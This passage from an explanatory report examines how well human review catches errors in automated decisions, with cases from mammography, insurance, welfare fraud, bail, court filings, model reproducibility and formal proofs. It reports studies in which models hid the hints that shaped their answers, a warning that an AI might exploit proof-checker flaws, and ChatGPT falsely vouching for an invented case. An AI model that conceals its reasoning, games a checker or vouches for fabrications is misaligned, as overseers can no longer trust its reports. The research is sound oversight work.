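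Screening with AI was no worse on the trial's main measure, interval cancers, which are diagnosed after a clear screening result and before the next round. HealthDay's *AI-Supported Mammography Screening Noninferior to Double Reading for Interval Cancer Rate* (2026) gives rates of 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without. Some headlines called this a 12% reduction, but the difference is about 11 women, and the trial was designed to show only that AI-supported reading was no worse. Sensitivity was significantly higher with AI than the 73.8% for double reading. Specificity was 98.5% in both groups, so false alarms were equally common. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* reports that radiologists had 44% less reading to do with AI.

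Other studies have kept the machine's reading separate from the radiologist's. AuntMinnie's *Breast AI comparable to radiologist double reading* describes a 2023 Swedish study in which AI replaced one of two independent readers. The radiologist and AI together performed about as well as two radiologists, with fewer false positives. A British evaluation covering 175,000 women also tried AI as the second reader. It tried AI as the arbiter when two human readers disagreed, too, according to HospiMedica's *AI Boosts Breast Cancer Detection and Cuts Screening Workload*.

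These results are evidence against always keeping an independent human check, since a very accurate machine can make up for some lost independence. But MASAI validated one combination of software and reading procedure, and its result might not hold for different software. The researchers could also judge the readings by cancers that appeared later, which no reader controlled, whereas a lender cannot observe whether the applicants it refused would have repaid.

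### Planted errors

Deliberately inserting errors tests whether a reviewer is checking the work, though it does not make the reviewer more independent. A random sample of real work is a poor test when errors are rare. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026) gives an example in which 20 of 1,000 outputs are defective. A representative sample of 100 contains two defects, so missing one of them changes the measured detection rate by 50 percentage points.

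Planted tests work best when the people being tested don't recognise them. The Houston Forensic Science Center adds mock cases to its analysts' ordinary workload, having studied how real evidence reaches each section so that the mock cases look genuine. According to *Solving Daubert's Dilemma for the Forensic Sciences Through Blind Testing*, the programme covers six forensic disciplines and should eventually give an error rate for each discipline as practised in that laboratory. Announced tests are less informative. In the 2023 bullet test, some examiners assumed that a match had to be present and guessed. The president of the company that sets the tests has also acknowledged commercial pressure to make them easier.

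A planted test can also show which steps people skip. In *Opioid Room of Horrors*, hospital staff gave a drug in a simulation that contained deliberate hazards. Only 55% noticed that the patient had a documented allergy, and 60% noticed that the name on the wristband did not match the record. When they double-checked, they completed a median of one of the seven items on the list. A hospital can use these results to retrain staff on the steps they skip instead of telling them to be more careful.

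Lavinda (2026), in *Known Good, Known Bad*, proposes a stricter design that pairs each case containing a planted error with a correct but otherwise identical one, to test whether the evaluator also raises false doubts. Lavinda first asks the evaluator neutrally to assess the result, then says that a teaching assistant thinks something is wrong, and finally asks for a line-by-line audit. Lavinda tested ChatGPT as an evaluator of chemistry results, but the design would also suit human reviewers.

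In a pilot of six conversations, the model caught three of five planted errors at the neutral stage and the other two after the hint. It raised speculative concerns about the correct case but still calculated the yield correctly. In one case it noticed a wrong unit but drew a wrong conclusion from the corrected figure, so Lavinda scores finding an error separately from repairing it. The pilot is too small to estimate detection rates, and some cases changed more than one detail. Still, the effect of the hint is a reason not to tell reviewers that a particular batch contains errors.

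Planting errors could also help the lender estimate how many real errors its reviewers miss. Suppose they catch 75% of planted errors and make 123 confirmed corrections to real cases. If real errors are as easy to spot as planted ones, the system made about 164 errors and the reviewers missed 41. If the planted errors are easier to spot, the estimate can be far too low. In the earlier example with a ρ of 0.5, the same 123 corrections came from 500 errors. A lender can easily plant typing mistakes, but it cannot plant a fault in its mortgage rule that nobody has discovered. Someone also has to write the planted cases, keep them realistic and make sure that no planted refusal reaches an applicant.

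### Making the check cheaper

Procedures that add work tend to become primed checks when staff are busy, so some designers try to make checking easier instead. In 2023 Vasconcelos and colleagues tested this approach on people who were solving mazes with an AI's help. Participants relied less on wrong answers when the explanation made checking the answer much easier than solving the maze. The result suggests that explanations often failed to help in earlier studies partly because many were nearly as hard to check as the task was to do.

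When people review a language model's answers, sources seem to help where explanations do not. In a 2025 experiment with 308 people, Sunnie Kim and colleagues found that explanations made participants rely more on a model's answers, both correct and incorrect. Sources made them rely less on the incorrect ones. A reader who opens a source can check the answer against something other than the model's own text.

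The lender could show an image of the payslip beside the figure of £2,400. This would cost money to build but add only seconds to each review, and it would give the employee a fair chance of catching the typing error within the minute available. It would not reveal the faulty mortgage rule. Because the software would choose which documents to show, the employee would also need separate access to the file to discover that a second payslip existed.

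## Deployed systems: how reviewers acted and what redoing the cases found

In experiments, researchers plant the errors, so they can count how many a reviewer misses. An organisation that uses an automated system seldom knows the right answers, so it mostly records how long reviewers spent on a case and how often they changed the result. Occasionally an organisation has redone its decisions, usually under pressure from courts or politicians, and the results are much better evidence of how many of the original decisions were wrong.

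### Seconds per claim at Cigna

The American health insurer Cigna processes some claims with a tool called PxDx ("procedure to diagnosis"), which compares the code for a test or treatment with the code for the patient's diagnosis. If Cigna's policy does not cover that procedure for that diagnosis, the tool marks the claim for denial and a company doctor signs the denial. In March 2023 the news organisations ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported from internal records that Cigna's doctors had denied more than 300,000 claims this way in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. A former Cigna doctor told the reporters that signing 50 took ten seconds.

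Cigna disputes this account. Patients sued, and in the *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), which both sides filed, the company called the 1.2-second figure inaccurate. It said that its doctors approved a denial only if they agreed with it after reviewing the procedure, the diagnosis code, the coverage policy and other basic information on the claim. In a public statement, Cigna adds that it uses PxDx for only about 50 low-cost procedures, automatically pays 94% of the claims it checks this way, and uses no algorithms or AI to do so. (Matching codes against a list is an algorithm in the ordinary sense of the word, though not AI.)

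The court has not decided who is right. It dismissed the patients' main claim and let two others go ahead. According to the *Joint Stipulation and Proposed Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026), the parties were still questioning witnesses in August 2026 and proposed a schedule that would give them until March 2027 to file arguments on whether the case can continue as a class action.

Another figure from the reporting does not depend on the disputed average. An internal spreadsheet listed 121,000 PxDx cases under one doctor for January and February 2022, and former Cigna doctors said these were all denials. If so, a doctor who worked eight hours every weekday and did nothing else would have had less than ten seconds for each.

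A doctor may need only ten seconds to confirm that two codes do not match, but the software has already checked that. Cigna's best argument is that each denial follows from a published rule, so a doctor who spent longer would reach the same result. If so, the denials' accuracy depends on the rule and the codes, and the doctor's signature does almost nothing to improve it.

One patient's case shows what the codes can leave out. Nick van Terheyden, himself a doctor, had a $350 blood test that found a vitamin D deficiency, and Cigna refused to pay for it. He appealed, and a second Cigna doctor upheld the refusal because his records showed no earlier deficiency, though he could hardly have documented one without a test. Seven months after the test, an outside doctor read his medical record and judged the test necessary, and Cigna paid. Neither this reversal nor the time the doctors took can show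 how many of the other denials were wrong. Very short reviews are good evidence only that nobody opened the patients' files.

### Counsellors and police officers who seldom disagreed

In 2014 Polish job centres began using software that sorted unemployed people into three profiles, which determined what help they could apply for. About a third of them fell into the third profile, for which most job centres offered almost nothing. Client counsellors at the centres could change the result. Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska report in *Changing social citizenship through information technology* that counsellors did so in 0.58% of cases, although 49.3% of them had used the option at least once.

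Many job centres were dissatisfied with the software, though it might have been right more than 99% of the time. *Poland*, by the research group AlgorithmWatch, which studies automated decisions, reports an official evaluation in which 44% of job centres called profiling useless in their daily work and 80% wanted the system changed. Counsellors also had reasons other than agreement to leave a profile alone. They had to type a justification for every change, and the software warned them that it recorded each one. They feared trouble with supervisors if someone later questioned the decision. They were also short of time. In December 2014 the average interview lasted 5.2 minutes, or about 20 seconds per required question.

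The override rate also does not count the influence counsellors could have on a person's profile by choosing answers that the software used to calculate it. They chose the answers to 16 of the 24 questions from fixed lists that the unemployed person could not see. The list of obstacles to finding work did not include homelessness. One counsellor ticked "too much competition" for homeless people whose main problem seemed to be the lack of an address, and "lack of job-seeking skills and self-presentation" for those with poor hygiene.

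It would have been hard to say which overrides were correct, because no document records a person's "employment potential". Later employment is an imperfect guide, since the profile itself affected how much help people received. The labour ministry also refused to disclose the scoring rules until a court ordered it to in 2016. Sztandar-Sztanderska, Kotnarowski and Zieleńska point out in *Czy algorytmy wprowadzają w błąd?*, a study of the Polish algorithm, that restricted access often leaves outsiders unable to tell whether a statistical model was applied correctly. In 2018 the Constitutional Court ruled against the system because parliament had not set out in law which data it could use, and the government then decided to abolish it.

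In Spain, the police use a system called VioGén to estimate whether a woman who has reported domestic violence will be attacked again. An officer enters her answers to a list of questions, and the software returns a risk level that guides how much protection she gets. Officers can overrule it, but they accept about 95% of the scores, according to a New York Times investigation carried by The Star as *An algorithm told police she was safe. Then her husband killed her* (2024). Eticas' outside audit, *Auditing the use of AI to assess risk. The case of Viogén*, gives the same figure. AlgorithmWatch's *In Spain, the VioGén algorithm attempts to forecast gender violence* attributes the figure to a 2014 study, so it may not reflect current practice.

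Unlike the Polish job centres, the Spanish authorities have some record of what happened to people after they were assessed. About 8% of the women whom VioGén placed at negligible risk, and 14% of those at low risk, reported further harm. The Times also found that, in a judicial review of the killings of 98 women whom the system had assessed, 55 of the women had been scored as negligible or low risk.

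Some women with accurate low scores will still be attacked, because a low score means that an attack is unlikely but possible. The low scores in these cases were therefore not necessarily errors that officers should have caught. Whether 55 out of 98 is a bad result depends on how many of all the women assessed had low scores. If 80% did, women with low scores were killed less often than the others, so the scores were of some use for predicting killings. If only half did, the scores were of no use. Police protection also makes the scores harder to judge, because a woman who scores high, gets protection and stays safe looks like a false alarm.

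None of this shows whether the officers' overrides helped. Finding out would require comparing women whose scores officers raised with similar women whose scores they left unchanged. The Spanish government announced a major overhaul of the programme in January 2025, after questions about its effectiveness, according to The Star's *Spain overhauls domestic violence system after criticism* (2025).

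Prisons in Catalonia use a system called RisCanvi to estimate whether inmates will reoffend. AlgorithmWatch's *In Catalonia, the RisCanvi algorithm helps decide whether inmates are paroled* reports that the professionals who make the final assessment seem to agree with the system in the great majority of cases. Auditors disagree about it. According to Euronews (2024), Eticas based its critical audit on the system as it was in 2015, while the audit firm Dribia, which had the justice ministry's data for 2015 to 2020, found no "serious discriminatory biases". A defender of the system says it has changed substantially since 2015. The professionals' high rate of agreement is consistent with either audit.

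### Judges who disagreed often

American judges have been much more willing to overrule a risk score. Many courts use software to estimate how likely a defendant is to miss court or be arrested again if released before trial. A 2011 Kentucky law required judges to consider such a score and made release without money bail the default for low-risk and moderate-risk defendants. Megan Stevenson, a legal scholar and economist, found in 2018 that judges changed their practice at first but then drifted back towards their old habits. The economist Alex Albright later found that judges were more likely to override the default for moderate-risk Black defendants than for similar white defendants.

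In 2023 Angelova, Dobbie and Yang tested whether bail judges' overrides had improved decisions. Just as a lender cannot observe whether refused applicants would have repaid, they could not observe how detained defendants would have behaved if released. But the court assigned cases to judges roughly at random, so the researchers could use the results of lenient judges, who released nearly everyone, to estimate what would have happened to people whom stricter judges detained.

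"Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion" found that 90% of the bail judges it studied did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and that most did no better than if they had overridden it at random. The other 10% beat the algorithm, apparently because they made better use of relevant information that it did not have. An administrator who saw only the override rates could not have told the two groups apart. A high override rate is therefore as hard to interpret as a low one until someone establishes the right answers, including for cases the reviewers did not override.

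### Michigan re-examines its fraud findings

Michigan redid past cases on a large scale, though not by choice. From October 2013, its Unemployment Insurance Agency used a $47 million computer system called MiDAS to identify fraudulent benefit claims and set penalties. The software decided most cases by itself and passed others to staff. The agency ended fully automated findings in August 2015. IEEE Spectrum's *Michigan's MiDAS Unemployment System* describes pressure from the federal government and a federal lawsuit, and says the agency had until then defended MiDAS against internal warnings. The agency then re-examined its past findings and published the results in stages.

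| Fraud findings re-examined | Cases | Reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Fully automated, first batch (December 2016) | 22,427 | 93% |
| Fully automated, final result (August 2017) | 40,195 | 85% |
| With staff involvement, partial result (May 2017) | 14,454 | 47.5% |
| With staff involvement, final result (August 2017) | 22,589 | 44% |

News reports usually put the error rate of the automated findings at 93%, the figure that FOX 17 (2016) and Michigan Public's *State review* (2016) reported for the first batch. Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017) gives a lower final figure, 85%, for all the automated findings that nobody had appealed. If that total includes the first batch, the agency reversed about 75% of the rest.

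The agency says that in most of the reversed cases, people had received benefits they were not entitled to but had not intended to commit fraud. So although 85% of the fraud findings were reversed on re-examination, the share of people who owed nothing was smaller. The reversals still mattered a great deal to claimants, because a fraud finding added a penalty to the debt.

### What the staff contributed

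The two groups of cases differed from the start, so the fall from 85% to 44% does not reliably measure how much human involvement helped. The software did not choose at random which cases to send to staff. Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *UIA reviewing remaining cases of potential fraud identified by computer* (2017) says that cases in the second group also involved contact with the claimant. Claimants in a later federal lawsuit, *Cahoo v. SAS Analytics*, alleged that MiDAS sent people a questionnaire and automatically found fraud if they did not reply in time. If so, people who never saw the questionnaire would be concentrated in the automated group, where nobody had heard their side.

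The re-examination also covered only cases that had ended in a fraud penalty, so its figures leave out any wrong accusations that investigators dropped. The figures are therefore consistent with investigators catching most of the errors or none of them. If the cases sent to investigators started out as bad as the automated ones, with 85 wrong accusations in every 100, investigators would have had to drop about 73 of those 85 to bring the share of wrong findings down to 44% without clearing anyone guilty. But if only 44% of the accusations were wrong when they reached the investigators, confirming every one would have produced the same figure.

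The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency reversed more than four in ten of the fraud findings that had involved a member of staff, so staff involvement alone did not make a finding reliable. The agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017), published when it had re-examined about half of these findings, reports that 72% of the reversed findings rested on its practice of averaging a person's wages over a whole quarter.

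Suppose someone earned $6,500 in the first six weeks of a 13-week quarter, then lost the job and claimed benefits for the other seven. Averaging spreads the wages over all 13 weeks, so the person appears to have earned $500 in every week of the claim. Staff used the same faulty rule as the software, so an investigator who repeated the agency's calculation would have accused the same person again. Checking the finding against the employer's quarterly report would not have revealed the error either, because the total was correct. The US Department of Labor later disallowed averaging wages this way.

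By that stage, wage averaging accounted for about a third of all the staff-involved findings that the agency had re-examined. The agency reversed these cases unless the employer supplied weekly figures, and employers often did not. Many of the reversals therefore reflect a lack of adequate evidence of fraud rather than evidence of innocence, and some of these people may have worked while claiming.

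New facts account for most of the remaining reversals. In 15%, the agency reached a claimant and learned something it had not known, and in 7.5% it received information only after its original decision. In another 5%, it found that it had not overpaid the claimant, so a fraud finding had no basis. An investigator might have caught those last cases by checking the payments first.

The re-examination has limits as evidence because the agency checked its own findings, its staff presumably knew the original result, and politicians were demanding that it repay people. But where staff contacted claimants and asked employers for weekly wages, they used primary evidence that the software had not. The agency said in August 2017 that it was refunding more than $20.8 million. In January 2024 a judge said he would approve a separate settlement of roughly $20 million for more than 3,000 people, according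 to Bloomberg Law's *Triple Payouts Approved for Jobless Claims Stripped by Faulty AI* (2024).

The claimants needed someone to ask their employers which weeks they had worked. Human involvement did not ensure this, since people had devised the wage-averaging practice and taken part in thousands of the findings that the agency later reversed. A lawyer for the claimants told Bloomberg Law that AI is not a substitute for human judgment. The agency had drawn much the same conclusion in 2015, when it gave every fraud decision to trained staff.

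### Why appeals are a poor measure of errors

In Michigan, claimants resolved 4,955 of the disputed fraud cases through appeals, while the agency reversed about 44,000 others that nobody had appealed. Organisations often cite appeals as the safeguard against errors that review misses, but these claimants may not have known about the finding, or may have lacked the time or money to fight it. Like the subpostmasters in the Horizon cases, they also had less access to the evidence than their accuser.

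Appeals can mislead in the other direction if someone treats the reversal rate as the system's error rate, because people are more likely to appeal when they have a strong case and often bring evidence that the original decision-maker never had. The Detroit radio station WDET reported that Michigan's Auditor General had found the computer wrong in more than 90% of appealed cases (*Levin*, 2016). That was close to the 85% for automated findings that nobody had appealed, but about twice the figure for findings that involved staff. Only redoing the cases could show which of these two figures the appeals figure would resemble.

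In 2018 the inspector general of the US Department of Health and Human Services reported on private insurers that run plans under Medicare, the public insurance program mainly for older people. Between 2014 and 2016, patients and their doctors appealed only about 1% of the insurers' denials, and the insurers overturned 75% of those appealed. Because so few denials were appealed, anywhere from less than 1% to more than 99% of all denials could have been wrong, based on these figures alone.

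For a 2022 report, the inspector general had experts re-examine a random sample of denials that 15 large insurers issued in one week of June 2019. The requests had met Medicare's rules in 13% of the refusals to authorise care in advance and 18% of the refusals to pay for care already given. The appeals data cover different years and types of denial, so the 75% and 13% figures are not exactly comparable, but the selection of cases for appeal must explain much of the gap. The inspector general attributed many of the wrong refusals to pay to staff who overlooked a document during manual review, or to software that the insurer had programmed incorrectly.

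In a lawsuit against the insurer UnitedHealth, patients' families allege that an algorithm called nH Predict has an error rate of 90%, because nine in ten of the denials that people appealed were reversed. They also allege that only about 0.2% of policyholders appeal. UnitedHealth denies that the tool makes coverage decisions. Even if these figures are right, the 90% comes from the small group who appealed rather than a random sample, so it isn't a reliable estimate of the algorithm's overall error rate.

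Insurers can estimate in advance how few people will appeal a denial. Cigna estimated in one document that 5% of people would appeal a PxDx denial, according to ProPublica. A former Cigna executive, who had not helped to develop PxDx, told the reporters that it would make financial sense for an insurer to deny everything and "see which ones come back on appeal". Cigna says that it does not profit from denials and that its doctors overturn them when they receive information showing that a test was necessary. Even if so, most denied claims get no check beyond the original signature, because few patients appeal.

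### Transcripts and citations that passed review

Redoing the work has also exposed errors in documents. *If your AI risk register says 'human review', send it back*, an opinion article by the British public-sector practitioner Karl Hopkins, describes the court case *Arbuckle v Tanner*. The case involved AI-generated transcripts that appeared to carry a real court transcriber's name, registration number and signature. The opposing lawyers obtained an independent transcript and found 39 discrepancies between it and the filed version. They then contacted the transcriber, who had neither transcribed nor certified the documents.

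Reading the filed transcripts more carefully would probably not have exposed either problem, since a wrong word can make sense and a copied signature looks real. The second transcript was an independent reproduction, and contacting the transcriber was what auditors call confirmation. This confirmation came from the person whose name was on the page, unlike the forged ones at McKesson & Robbins. Hopkins does not say how long the transcripts were or how many of the 39 discrepancies mattered, so the number is not an error rate.

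In *US v. Smith*, an AI-generated transcript of a police interview seemed to show that the suspect had asked for a lawyer, which could have kept his statements out of evidence. In June 2026 the judge found that the apparent request was a transcription mistake, according to eDiscovery Today's *AI-Generated Transcript Mistake Doesn't Impact Court Ruling* (2026).

Careful reading sometimes catches errors. 404 Media's *A Court Reporter Submitted AI-Generated Errors in Official Court Transcript, Judge Says* reports that in July 2026 an Indiana judge noted errors in an official transcript that looked to him like the work of AI, and reminded court reporters to proofread. He could spot them because they looked wrong, but nothing in the text would have alerted him to a fluent mistake, such as a missing "not".

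Invented citations are the most familiar example of AI errors in work that a professional has signed. In *Mata v. Avianca*, a 2023 New York case, a lawyer filed a brief citing several court decisions that ChatGPT had made up. He had asked ChatGPT whether one of them was real, and it answered yes. The airline's lawyers searched legal databases for the decisions and could not find them.

The number of known cases has since grown quickly. eDiscovery Today's *Human in the Loop Is Not Enough to Ensure Success* gave a running total of 1,812 examples in late July 2026. It does not define an example, but the figure probably comes from legal researcher Damien Charlotin's public database of court decisions about invented citations and other AI-generated material.

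Any such total counts only the errors that somebody noticed. It does not measure what share of AI-assisted filings contain invented citations, and it may rise because more lawyers use AI or because more judges check citations. It also over-represents errors that are easy to prove. Anyone with access to a legal database can confirm in a minute that a case does not exist. It takes much longer to show that a lawyer has cited a real case that does not support the argument, a mistake lawyers made long before AI.

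Unlike most business documents, court filings also have an opponent with a reason to check them. Hom (2026) writes in *AI Output* that well-known accounting firms have published material with sources that AI had invented and human review had not caught. In 2025, for example, Deloitte's Australian firm agreed to refund part of its fee of about A$440,000 for a government report after Christopher Rudge, an academic at the University of Sydney, noticed references to publications that did not exist, including a book attributed to a colleague. Deloitte and the government department had both had the report before Rudge read it, but he knew the field well enough to doubt that the book was real.

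Invented sources can reach the final document even after a reviewer finds them. Hopkins describes a Florida case, *JMOR Properties v Artist Alley Townhomes*, in which a lawyer told an appeal court that he had found fabricated authorities in an AI-generated draft and prepared a corrected version without them. Someone filed the uncorrected draft instead. Hopkins recommends tying each approval to a specific version of a document, so that nobody can unknowingly send out a different one.

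## Whether an AI output can be reproduced or proved correct

Michigan's staff could work out afterwards what their software had done, because averaging wages is simple arithmetic. A lender whose system runs on a large language model would find this harder. If an applicant challenges last year's refusal, the lender may be unable to reproduce it, and the reasons the model gave may not be the ones that determined its answer. For some kinds of work neither problem matters, because a computer can check the answer however it was produced.

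### Running the same case twice

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It calculates a probability for every possible next token, and the software around it picks one. To repeat a decision exactly, the lender needs the same version of the model, which the vendor may have updated without changing the product's name. It also needs the same input, including standing instructions that the employee never sees. Many systems search for documents and add them to the input, so the lender needs the lending policy and the credit report as they were on the day of the decision. Finally, it needs the same settings, especially the temperature, which controls how often the software picks a token other than the most likely one.

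At a temperature of zero, the software always picks the most likely token, so the same input should always give the same output, but often it does not. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published by the AI company Thinking Machines in September 2025, describes sending the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to an openly available model 1,000 times at temperature zero. The model returned 80 different answers, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City".

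The variation comes from rounding. Computers store numbers with limited precision, so the order in which they add them affects the total. Adding 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracting 10²⁰ gives 0, because rounding wipes out the 0.1, but subtracting 10²⁰ from itself and then adding 0.1 gives 0.1. Thinking Machines found that the operations a model uses to write text give identical results whenever the whole batch of work is identical. The variation therefore doesn't come from chips running many calculations in parallel and finishing them in an unpredictable order, as engineers often thought.

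An applicant's result can depend on how busy the server was, because a server processes several users' requests together and the software divides up its additions differently depending on how many requests are in the batch. The resulting numerical differences are tiny and change the choice of token only when two candidates are almost equally likely, but once one token differs, everything after it can differ too. A lender should expect the most trouble with borderline applicants, for whom "approve" and "refuse" may be almost equally likely.

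Thinking Machines fixed the problem by making the software add numbers in the same order whatever the size of the batch. All 1,000 answers about Feynman were then identical. The fix made the software slower. In a test on a smaller model, 1,000 requests took 26 seconds with standard software and 42 seconds with an improved version of the fix. Results may still differ between types of chip or versions of the software.

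### What a log has to hold

Some laws require deployers to keep logs, but a record of who approved what and when is not enough for a re-run. The lender would need at least these items:

| What to record | What goes wrong without it |
|---|---|
| Exact version of the model | The lender tests a newer model under the same name |
| Complete input, including standing instructions | The re-run leaves out text that shaped the answer |
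| Text of every retrieved document, and the results of any searches or calculations | The policy or credit record may have changed since |
| Temperature, random seed and other settings | The software may pick different tokens |
| Type of chip, software versions, and whether batch size affects the arithmetic | Rounding may tip a near-tie the other way |
| Complete output, time of the run and any failed attempts | There is nothing reliable to compare the re-run with |

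*Trust, but verify, audit and attribute* (Eigner, Süli and Hollós, 2026) describes research-checking software that keeps many of these records. The software stores a hash of each file, which is a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the contents. It also keeps failed calls as well as successful ones. A lender's log should include failed calls too, because otherwise an employee could run a case repeatedly and save only the answer they wanted.

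Even researchers, who have more reason than most to make their work repeatable, often don't publish everything needed to reproduce it. *Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) covers 24 systems that carry out research by themselves. Developers had released the code for 83% of them, but had released the seeds or execution traces needed to reproduce a run for only 38%. A lender that rents its model from a vendor may find a decision even harder to reproduce, because the vendor controls the chips and software and may retire the model before anyone complains about the decision.

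An exact re-run of the £2,400 refusal would show only that the log is accurate. A re-run is more useful when the lender changes only one item. If the system refuses the applicant at £2,400 and accepts her at £4,200, the salary made the difference. Without the fix for batch size, the lender would have to run each version many times to be sure that the salary, and not the load on the server, had changed the answer.

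### Why the model's own account is not enough

Reading the model's reasoning would be quicker. Many current models write out their steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer. To test whether these steps reveal what influenced an answer, researchers add a hint to a question, such as a suggestion that one option is correct. If the model switches to that option, they check whether its reasoning mentions the hint.

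Chen and colleagues ran this test in 2025. When a hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time. Reasoning that left out the hint tended to be longer, so readers could not treat length as a sign of candour. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) extended the test to 12 openly available models, using 498 multiple-choice questions and the same six kinds of hint. Acknowledgement rates ranged from 39.7% to 89.9%.

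The part of the output that an employee sees also matters. In a keyword search, Young found acknowledgements in about 87.5% of the models' working but in only about 28.6% of their final answers. Many products show users only the final answer, and a lender that stores only that answer loses most of this evidence.

These percentages depend on how researchers measure them. Young reports that three ways of classifying the same 10,276 cases gave overall rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart. He also ran the models through an online service at temperature zero, so a few answers may have changed because of rounding rather than the hint.

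*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) raises the more basic objection that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning the hint. A person might look for an argument because a colleague suggested the conclusion, then rely on the argument and never mention the colleague. The tests therefore show that written reasoning is incomplete, not that it is invented. Written reasoning may also be improving. *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (2025) found that models trained to reason mention such hints significantly more often than models without that training.

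Even incomplete reasoning can give the lender something to check. If the model writes that it discounted an applicant's income because she is self-employed, someone can compare that with the lending policy. But if the reasoning does not mention her nationality, that tells the lender very little about whether nationality affected the result. The lender would learn more by changing the nationality in the application and running the case again.

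### The proof that exhausted its referees

Some answers can be checked without knowing how they were produced. Finding two whole numbers above 1 that multiply to 8,633 takes a while by hand, but anyone can multiply 89 by 97 in a minute to confirm the answer, whether it came from a computer or a guess. Mathematicians have extended this kind of checking to arguments far too long for anyone to read.

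In 1611 Johannes Kepler wrote that no arrangement of equal balls is denser than the pyramid in which grocers stack oranges, which fills about 74% of the space. Thomas Hales and Samuel Ferguson announced a proof in 1998 that relied on large computer calculations and a long written argument. Hales (2024), in *The Formal Proof of the Kepler Conjecture*, recalls that a journal assigned twelve referees, who worked for years until they "became exhausted and quit". They found the claims they examined essentially correct but could not check them all. According to the National Academies, the editor told Hales that the referees had "not been able to certify the correctness of the proof" and would not be able to in future. The journal published the proof anyway, though the full version did not appear until 2006.

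Hales had by then begun to rewrite the proof for a proof assistant, a program that accepts a step only if it follows from axioms or earlier results by fixed rules of logic. The main one he used, HOL Light, has ten such rules and three mathematical axioms. A kernel of a few hundred lines of code enforces them. A sound kernel rejects any invalid step, however long the proof is, so mathematicians can focus on checking those few hundred lines.

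The kernel's check is also reliable even if the software that finds the proof has bugs. One part of Hales's argument required showing that each of 43,078 sets of inequalities had no solution. Ordinary software searched for multipliers that made the inequalities add up to a contradiction, and the proof assistant then did only the multiplication and addition. A bug in the search could have produced multipliers that failed the check, but it could not have made a false claim pass.

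The project finished in 2014 after about 20 work-years, with half a million lines of proof. Hales, Adams and colleagues (2015) report in *A formal proof of the Kepler conjecture* that they corrected hundreds of small errors along the way. The formal proof settled whether Kepler was right, which the referees had been unable to do. But Hales and colleagues point out that they formalised a substantially revised proof, so they cannot say that the original, which the referees had read, was free of errors.

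### Seventeen million lines

AI has since made formal proofs much easier to write. Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, reports that in 2026 Anthropic produced a 13-million-line formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days. Anthropic used Lean, now the most popular proof assistant among mathematicians.

On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, published an even longer proof, of the Riemann hypothesis, which he had found with the company's AI model, Claude. The hypothesis dates from 1859 and concerns the zeros of a function that encodes the prime numbers. *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Maier, 2026) reports that Alpöge posted a four-page note but no paper. The proof was 17 million lines of Lean. A referee who read one line every ten seconds, eight hours a day without a day off, would need 16 years to read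 it.

The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof as correct the next day. Dozens of people had compiled the code on their own machines and obtained the same file, which sets out every step in raw form. Several checking programs then accepted that file. Sutherland's *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) records that one of these programs, written separately from Lean's kernel, took less than 28 minutes. Sutherland ran his checks with the help of Claude Code, an agent from the company whose model had helped to find the proof, but the checking programs determined the results, and other people ran checks too.

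Using several checkers guards against a flaw in any one of them. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on the mathematician Kevin Buzzard's blog, reports that Lean has had such a flaw. An AI system rewarded for getting proofs accepted might learn to exploit a flaw like this. Separately written checkers can share mistakes, as the students' radar programs did. But two of the checkers that accepted the Riemann proof come with their own formal proof, based on set theory, that they cannot accept a false proof. The Lean and Mathlib communities also ran the checks on a file that contained no executable code, so nothing hidden in the original source could interfere.

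### What people still have to read

A proof assistant establishes that a formal statement follows from the axioms, but it cannot establish that the statement means what mathematicians intended. Xena gives an example that looks like Fermat's Last Theorem: for all natural numbers a, b, c and n, with n at least 3, aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ. In Lean the natural numbers include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement is false.

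That mistake would come to light because nobody could prove the statement. A statement that is true but easier than the intended one is more dangerous, since its proof will pass every check. In October 2026 OpenAI released more than 700 AI-written mathematics papers, 290 of them with Lean code. According to Xena, the code for about 38 of the 290 did not state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to settle a question in algebra that had been open since 1960, but the main theorem in its code is a corollary from the same paper. OpenAI had not claimed that the code proved the paper's main theorem, but a reader who saw that the paper came with Lean code could easily assume it did.

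For the Riemann hypothesis, people had to read only a short, familiar formal statement. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) had described this statement in Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics, more than a year before the proof existed. Experts had vetted it, and nobody could have adjusted it to suit the proof. Two separate tools then confirmed that Alpöge's code proved exactly that statement.

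His release also covered a family of related functions, and the statements about those were new. Artificial Wasteland's *The Twenty Lines* goes through the twenty-odd lines that a person has to read and shows two places where changing "less than" to "less than or equal to" would make the theorem false. An expert who knows what the lines should state can manage twenty of them. Other statements are much harder to review. A reader of a recent formal version of the classification of finite simple groups, a major theorem of algebra, would have to check about 5,600 lines of definitions, and Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have done so carefully.

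### Programs that come with proofs

Most programmers rely on tests, which run a program on chosen inputs and compare the results with known answers. Tests don't directly show how the program handles other inputs. Eigner and colleagues cite work in which researchers made a standard benchmark's tests more thorough, and a substantial share of the AI-written programs that had passed then failed. A formal proof can cover every input that the specification allows.

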